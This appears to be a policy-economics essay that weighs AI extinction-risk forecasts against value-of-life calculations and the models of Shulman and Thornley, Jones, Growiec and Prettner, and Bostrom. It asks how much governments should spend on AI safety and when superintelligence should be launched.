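
The method may also explain why the concerned and skeptical forecasters disagree. Lohn gives their estimates as 25% and 0.1%. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence for safety. This would be the case if the skeptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Nobody asked them for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn thinks it more likely that their beliefs in catastrophe differ too, because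 the concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

The proposal shows how much experts don't know, but it gives a government no guidance on how to act on that ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves out I, the ignorance term. If the skeptics instead split their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, their probability would rise from 0.1% to about 25%, with no new evidence. Combining experts' estimates creates a similar problem. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's total is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe rises to 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges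 that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts' triplets would be as hard to verify as their probabilities.

Applied to the present-people argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection amounts to asking for high belief, because they want strong evidence before the state restricts anyone. Someone who thinks high plausibility is enough to justify restrictions needs a decision rule other than expected value, such as a form of precaution.

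### From the risk to the effect of a rule

Even with an accurate forecast of extinction, a government would not know what a regulation achieves. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and then ask how much deflection would help. AI has no such natural baseline, because customers want products that do what they ask, so companies already try to make their systems controllable.

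Most estimates of AI risk also include a guess about what governments will do. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who gives a low probability because they expect regulation may still think it is necessary. The case for regulation depends on the risk without it, which may be higher than the published figure.

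The panel's two scenarios come closer to what a regulator needs. The median expert gave 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. But the eight-point difference doesn't measure the effect of any particular rule. Progress might be slow because AI turns out to be hard to improve, which would also make it less dangerous. Alexander says researchers still have to test AI forecasters on conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another.

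## What is a small cut in the risk worth to people alive today?

If a government knows how much a measure would cut the risk of extinction, it can put a money value on that cut. Two well-known calculations do this using the value of a statistical life (VSL), and both imply that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Both depend on guesses about how much risk the money would remove.

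### How agencies arrive at the VSL

Economists estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by looking at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for 2025. The US Environmental Protection Agency points out that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

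EPA (2024) explains that the figure would ideally come from the people a policy protects and concern the type of risk it reduces. Agencies rarely have the time or money for this, so they borrow figures from existing studies. For AI, this means valuing a cut in extinction risk with a number derived largely from the wages of people in dangerous jobs.

One of the agencies that made the method standard is also cutting back its use. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that EPA will stop calculating the money value of lives saved by rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considers its past valuations too uncertain. But uncertainty about a value is a poor reason to leave it out, because an agency that prices a rule's costs but not the deaths it prevents gives those deaths no weight in the comparison.

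### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates of the risk over a century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the total is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of fewer than nine billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's AI figure includes outcomes in which people lose control of their future but survive, so this calculation may overstate the expected deaths.

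They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that cut as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
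4. If the government pays all the costs now and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes the package worth about $517 billion to them.

These choices are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

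The weak part of this argument is the cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which they assume. They defend the figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that differ from ours only in the things we are uncertain about, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it is a judgment unsupported by data. If the package cut the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, it would not be worth $400 billion to Americans alive today on the cautious assumptions.

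The calculation is also of little use for judging AI policy. Of the $319.6 billion in itemized costs, about $176 billion is for pandemic programs in the Biden administration's 2023 budget and $122 billion is for a network to detect new pathogens in water. AI's share is only the $10 billion or so for research. The pandemic measures would probably be worthwhile even if no pandemic could kill billions. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the US at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

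The AI research can be evaluated separately at the same prices. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to living Americans, $10 billion of research would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. Because the required cut is so small, the case for funding the research is strong, but this doesn't show that a rule that stops or delays AI systems would be worth its cost.

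### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI on its own and gives no weight to future generations. Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back on economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

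The value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a more direct argument. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). People could spread this cost over time, since it would protect all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. Jones suggests that if the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. That amount would be right only if the spending removed the whole risk.

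The model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V,

where u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption:

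u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V.

Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk could be optimal. This figure is the product of effectiveness, the risk and the value of life, or 0.01 × 1% × 180. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Parson's rule, E = a·P(E)·L, is the same formula in different notation, with a equal to 0.01.

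Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so a full answer requires a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α determines how fast spending shrinks the removable part. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half the removable risk, which Jones restates in later slides as a fall from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

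| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend is lower than the baseline if money is less effective, because the spending is then hardly worth the money. It is also lower if money is more effective, because a smaller budget is then enough.

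Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk of 0% to 2% and a VSL of $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Jones drew every value within a range with equal probability because nobody knows which values are more likely. The 65.1% depends on that choice and on the ranges Jones picked, so it is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP would be right.

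### When the best spending is zero

In Jones's model, spending nothing is best if even the first dollar of safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption. This happens roughly when

ξ·T·W < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline case, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If money were five times less effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. The same is true if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

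Since W is proportional to the risk, the best spending in the baseline case is zero when the risk is below about 0.33% per decade. Jones's exact equation gives a cut-off of about 0.24%.

But Jones's figures are inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the end of the decade, when people have fewer years left, so that cut is worth about $25,000 per person, less than a fifth of what it would cost.

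The units don't match because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with income over a ten-year period. Measured in decades of consumption, the value of life is 18 rather than 180. With this correction, the cut-off rises tenfold, to between 2.4% and 3.3% per decade. The best level of spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero in the baseline case, where the risk is 1%, and it also falls to zero in most of the simulations.

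The correction weakens the rough product much less. An effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a VSL of $10 million still justify spending $1,000 per person over the decade, which is $100 a year each, or about $34 billion a year for the US. In the slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. At $10 million per life, that sum pays for itself if it cuts Americans' risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. On the baseline curve it would cut the risk by only about 0.001 points, so money would have to be roughly three times as effective as Jones assumed to justify spending that much.

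### Comparing the cut-offs with the forecasts

None of the forecasters discussed earlier gave a risk per decade. Simple division, which assumes that the risk is the same in every decade, gives these figures:

| Forecast | Total over the century | Per decade | Cut-off of 0.24–0.33% | Corrected cut-off of 2.4–3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.12% | 0.02% | Below | Below |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.05% | Below | Below |
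| AI experts | 3% | 0.4% | Above | Below |
| AI researchers | 5% | 0.5% | Above | Below |
| Concerned group | 20% | 2.6% | Above | Within |

Only the superforecasters' and AI experts' figures are for extinction alone.

Spreading the risk evenly over time may mislead, because the danger from AI probably depends on when AI becomes able to overpower people. If the AI experts' entire 3% fell within one decade, it would lie within the corrected range. If that decade is still far off, the risk in the next ten years is lower than the table suggests. Shulman and Thornley also assume a constant rate, and they say the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. The forecasts may also be too low for this comparison, because Jones's cut-off is for the risk with no spending on safety.

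### Does a value for small risks apply to extinction?

According to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2017), the agency uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) for policies that make "marginal changes in relatively small risks". The studies behind the VSL often concern changes of about 1 in 10,000 in a person's annual chance of dying. Multiplying the VSL by a much larger risk soon gives sums that people couldn't pay. At $10 million per life, a person would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, which is more than most people have.

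This problem affects Jones's argument more than Shulman and Thornley's. Their package would reduce each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year, which is well within the usual range. Jones considers cutting the risk by up to half a percentage point, or 1 in 200.

A harder question is whether the death of everyone is only as bad, for the people alive, as the sum of their separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published response to Jones, points out that neither Covid-19 nor the usual uses of the VSL involve extinction. Chevalier looks for evidence in what the US spends on defense against asteroids:

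1. The annual risk of an asteroid collision fatal to the US, or to a large part of it, is about 2.4 in a million without any defense.
2. NASA's program to find and deflect asteroids may have halved this. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000.
3. For 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,000 lives in expectation.
4. The program cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

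This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. Chevalier suggests that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that they find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.

A simpler explanation for the low price per life, however, is that asteroid defense may be a bargain. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 may have been willing to pay $500. The figures would show a low value for life only if the government had turned down further asteroid defense that cost, say, $3 million per life. Chevalier assumes that more spending would save lives at the same rate, but acknowledges that the technology may not work that way.

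Extinction could also be worse for living people than the sum suggests. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job can expect their children to survive them, but extinction would kill the children too. The EPA Science Advisory Board agrees that people may value a reduction in everyone's risk differently from a reduction in their own, but it found the research too undeveloped to support an adjustment. So the VSL could be too high or too low for extinction, and existing evidence does not show which.

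### How much risk can money remove?

Neither calculation has evidence for its effectiveness figures. In the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts two question marks over Jones's 0.01. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) also asked what Jones had assumed about the reduction in risk per dollar. The commenter noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones's curve assumes that spending can never raise the risk.

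The two calculations rest on very different guesses about how much a given sum would cut the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut it by at least 0.1 percentage points, while on Jones's baseline curve the same sum would cut it by about 0.005 points. The spending packages differ, since most of Shulman and Thornley's money goes to pandemics, but a twentyfold difference is easily enough to turn a good investment into a bad one.

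Jones's curve also makes the first dollar spent on safety only slightly more effective than the dollars that follow. Real safety measures vary far more. Some tests or security improvements might remove a noticeable part of the risk for a few million dollars, and a government would want to buy those even if it rejected everything else. A model without such cheap first steps can give an optimal budget of zero when the right budget is small but positive. Jones's cut-offs therefore indicate when very large spending would be a mistake, but they are a poor guide to whether a government should do anything at all.

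### A planner who can refuse the technology

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI whatever happens. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who acts for humanity and can choose not to develop it. If people keep control, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over and shares human goals, growth rises to 30%. If AI takes over but doesn't share them, everyone dies at once.

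The planner compares the two choices. Let W₀ be the total welfare without the takeover, W_A the welfare if it goes well, and p the probability of extinction. The planner accepts the gamble only if

(1 − p)·W_A > W₀.

In the baseline case, the highest acceptable p is 0.28%. (The paper's table gives the probability as 0.0028, which one sentence miswrites as 0.0028%.) This limit is extremely sensitive to θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner use a baseline θ of 1.5. With a θ of 1, the planner would accept a risk of 45%, and with a θ of 2, only about 0.001%.

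The result also depends on the minimum level of consumption, at which the model gives life zero utility. The paper's tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. When θ is 1.5, they already have more than 99% of the highest possible utility. Even limitless wealth could add less than half a percent, so the planner accepts little risk to get it. If people consumed only 47 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9%, so the 0.28% figure is not a reliable limit for policy.

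It also counts people not yet born, because the planner adds up average welfare forever, discounted at 3% a year. If welfare stayed constant, about 30% of the total would come more than 40 years from now, when many of today's adults will be dead.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk, this time with θ at 1. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. They say the planner would pay at least 10% even on the estimate of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%. But that calculation starts when AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance that it kills everyone at once and a further 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. The total risk is about 2%, some 200 times LeCun's estimate, which is so low mainly because he thinks a takeover is very unlikely.

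Their complaint that the world spends too little on AI safety would hold even with smaller figures. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but even the corrected version of Jones's rough calculation would justify spending hundreds of times the 2020 amount in the US alone.

### Does fear of extinction make people less patient?

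Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that knowing about the danger of extinction may make people less willing to prevent it, because people who may die soon have less reason to save for later. If m is a person's annual chance of dying from ordinary causes and M is the annual chance of human extinction, a selfish person values a benefit next year at (1 − m)(1 − M) times the same benefit now.

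People who care about their descendants are more patient. If births balance deaths, a family continues even though its members die, so the risk of ordinary death, m, drops out and only 1 − M, the chance of avoiding extinction, remains. A rise in M therefore always makes people less patient, even if they care about their descendants, and makes investments that pay off later less attractive, including those that would prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will work, because they can then expect a lower risk once they adopt it and so become more patient again.

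The effect is tiny for a modest risk. A 1% chance of extinction per decade is about 0.1% a year, which would raise a discount rate of 3% to 3.1% and lower the value of a benefit ten years away by about 1%. A higher risk also gives a safety measure more risk to remove, and in Jones's model this matters far more, since the best level of spending rises with the risk. The paradox could be important if people expected extinction within a few years, but it does little to explain why governments neglect a risk of 1% or 3% over a century.

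### From paying for safety to restricting AI

All these calculations treat safety as something a government can buy. Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 raises the same problem, because Americans lost 4% of GDP mostly by giving up activities they would otherwise have continued, which is closer to a restriction on AI than to a research budget.

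A given cut in risk is worth the same whether it comes from regulation or research. If a licensing rule cuts Americans' risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, that cut is worth about $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. The costs of regulation need a separate estimate because they include compliance, enforcement, and products that are delayed or never released.

Whether a measure is worth its cost also depends on whether other countries help pay for it. Chevalier notes that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, so other countries may benefit without paying. Shulman and Thornley see this as an opportunity for cooperation. By their cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage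 points is too expensive for the US alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

Restrictions depend more on other countries' cooperation than research spending does. If the US alone pays for safety research, the research still gets done. But Chevalier warns that if the US slows its own AI companies, countries that badly want the economic gains may take more risks, which would cancel some of the benefit. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also discourage AI development, so its downsides for people alive today would include a delay in whatever benefits AI would bring them.

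## Could people alive today gain more from hurrying AI than from slowing it?

A long delay to make AI safer is harder to justify if we count only people alive today than on the longtermist argument, which also counts future generations. If humanity could last for millions of years, fifty years spent making AI safer is a short time by comparison. But most people now alive would die within those fifty years, and if AI could have cured the diseases that killed them, they would have died because of the delay. Leaving out future generations therefore removes the main reason to accept a long delay. It might even mean that living people should want AI sooner, despite a modest risk of extinction.

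### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that makes them much richer. Society can choose whether to use the technology in this work, unlike in Jones's later model of safety spending. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), contains two models.

In the simpler one, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% risk of extinction. A planner decides how many years to use it, and growth stops when the AI does. Americans today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra goods. The planner should stop the AI when

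value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk.

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so the planner stops when the multiple has risen from 6 to 10.

How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of about 55 (e⁴). At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over those years is 33% (1 − e^(−0.4)). But if the annual risk is 2%, the planner should never start, because the multiple is already above 5 (10% ÷ 2%).

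Jones measures this loss of value with γ, the same parameter as Growiec and Prettner's θ. Log utility corresponds to a γ of 1. If γ is 2, the planner stops once consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and brings a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

The 33% also depends on assuming that the economy doesn't grow without AI. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024), a forum post that extends the model, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With almost logarithmic utility, the planner then uses the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk from 31% to 14%.

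Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. Society either adopts the AI or never does, and adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk at which adoption is worthwhile.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
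|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In later slides, Jones rounds these results to a risk of 33% with log utility, 2% or less with more risk aversion, and 25% if AI also halves mortality. The 2% matches only the last row of the table, since the limit is 4.9% when γ is 2.

### Why longer life changes the answer

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. On the scale Jones uses for a γ of 2, a year of life today is worth 6, and a year with infinite consumption would be worth 7. So even infinite consumption could improve a year of life by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that improvement anyway. Extinction would take away all 6. The planner therefore accepts only a 7% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Log utility has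 no ceiling, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk.

This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, because a person who lives twice as long gets twice as many years worth 6 or more. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". From a selfish point of view, dying of cancer is no different from dying because AI kills everyone, so a person can trade one risk directly against the other. If everyone lived for a fixed number of years and nobody discounted the future, AI that doubled this number would be worth an extinction risk of up to 50%, because a 50% chance of living twice as long gives the same expected number of years.

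Jones's planner counts people not yet born and discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. A selfish person who discounts their own future at 1% would use the same equation and get the same limits. Jones also assumes a life expectancy of 100 years, which is generous. For someone with 40 years left and a γ of 2, the limit is 40% when AI halves their mortality. Restricting the model to people alive today therefore strengthens the case for speed.

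Like the VSL calculations, the equation treats extinction as no worse than the sum of individual deaths. Jones notes that many people feel it is worse. If they are right, all the limits in the table are too high.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that people alive today could gain from hurrying AI. Bostrom does not define superintelligence precisely, but the term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Critics have compared building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient. Without it, the risk of dying on any one day is small, but the disease will eventually kill them. Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because aging will kill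 them if nothing else does.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would, if it didn't kill everyone, give people of all ages the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and someone who kept it for life could expect to live for 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

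(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Both limits are far above a modest risk. If people alive today had to choose between taking a 5% risk of extinction now and giving up superintelligence forever, even the smaller benefit would justify the risk.

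The 97% depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 more years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 only about 33, so the limit falls to 44%. It would fall further for someone who sees little value in living beyond a normal lifespan. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would justify much longer delays, but thinks people hold it mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how large a risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of living for centuries.

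### When is it worth waiting?

Few supporters of regulation want to give up advanced AI forever, so the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

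p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19%, and anyone who thinks the risk is already lower should launch at once. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, waiting achieves much more, and p* falls to 3.4%. If it removes only 1% a year, p* is 69%. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to matter, since a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress.

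Discounting the future by 3% a year favors a later launch, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries more than the value of the next few decades. At 10% annual safety progress, it lowers p* from 19% to 15%. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, p* rises to 25%, because each year of waiting is spent in the worse condition. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, p* would rise only to 34%, because people would still want to improve their chances of reaching it.

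The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* combine both refinements with a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. For the lower levels of initial risk, they give these waiting times:

| Risk removed by safety work each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years |
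| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 1.2 months | 5.4 months | 9 months | 11.3 months |

When the risk is modest, the model almost always recommends launching at once or within months. This seriously challenges the argument for strong regulation, because both the model and the argument count only people alive today and rely on expected value.

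Houlden tested a pause in Jones's framework, where the benefit of AI is wealth instead of longer life. A six-month pause that cut the annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% reduced welfare in most cases, by up to about 0.4%. In the most favorable case, it increased welfare by 3.27%. Houlden later found an error in a separate calculation of the best pause length. With the error corrected, pausing is the best choice in some cases where it was not before.

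### What a year's delay costs

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, which makes 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If superintelligence would end all these deaths on the day of its launch, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

This standard is hard to meet when the risk is modest. If the baseline risk is 10%, a year of extra safety work would have to remove about a thirteenth of it to justify the delay. If the baseline is 3%, the median estimate of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the work would have to remove a quarter. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely.

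But the assumption that AI would end all ordinary deaths at once is extreme, and the required cut shrinks quickly under weaker assumptions:

| What a successful launch would do | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| End all ordinary deaths at once | 0.76 percentage points |
| Prevent half of them | 0.38 |
| Add 20 years to each life | 0.25 |
| End all ordinary deaths, but a year's delay to AI sets medicine back by only a month | 0.06 |

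The third row is smaller than the first because someone who dies during the delay loses only the 20 extra years, while the average person loses all 60 in an extinction. The last row applies if something other than AI holds medicine back. Bostrom argues that AI just short of superintelligence would not quickly reduce mortality, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence might face the same obstacles.

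Even if every cure takes ten years to reach patients, launching AI a year later makes each cure arrive a year later, and people die in that extra year. Delay does less harm only if part of the medical work can go ahead in the meantime, for example if researchers use weaker AI systems or build factories and run trials that would be needed anyway.

A licensing rule that delayed AI by a year and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would lead to more deaths than it prevented in every row of the table except the last. It would be much easier to justify if it delayed a launch by only a month.

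Bostrom's timing model also overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that constant rate gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is 0.76%, since much of the world's population is young and most people alive today will die decades from now. If we use the actual rate and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, p*, the risk below which launching is best, falls from 19% to about 6%. With an initial risk of 10%, it is best to launch immediately under Bostrom's basic model but to wait a few years under the corrected version. With an initial risk of 5% or less, an immediate launch is still best under both at that rate of safety progress.

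### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use its abilities to help them. In a more detailed model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months after that point, fast for about a year, slower for several years, and very slow after that. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach this capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development before that point.

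Bostrom also lets developers test the system during the pause. They start out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a very risky system, but they can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

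This advice assumes that the dangerous moment is the launch. If a system could escape or be stolen while developers were still studying it, building it sooner would bring the danger sooner. The advice also depends on informative tests, and METR's reviewers doubted that tests for misalignment would be informative.

The advice is also hard to carry out without regulation. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily gives up some of its lead over competitors, but estimates that lead at only a few months. A pause of a year or more would need an agreement between developers or a government with the power to stop them. Bostrom worries that such a pause might move research to less careful countries or into military programs, or might never end. It might also let computing power accumulate, so that progress became dangerously fast once it ended. Bostrom thinks licensing that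 allowed a launch only after a system met a safety standard might be better in theory than a ban, but officials would struggle to define the standard precisely.

These are reasons to choose the timing and form of regulation carefully. Regulation is still needed, because someone has to be able to stop a launch at the point where Bostrom thinks a pause would help most.

### Would it be right to kill 97% of people?

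Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a procedure certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years is therefore exactly as good as an AI launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would call the procedure monstrous. The launch looks even worse to someone who cares at all about humanity's survival, because the procedure would leave roughly a quarter of a billion people who could rebuild, while the launch would probably leave nobody.

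Bostrom replies that 97% is only the highest risk at which a launch still raises life expectancy, and that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable. The later models add considerations that the simplest one leaves out. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. The lottery would also leave some people with centuries of life and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

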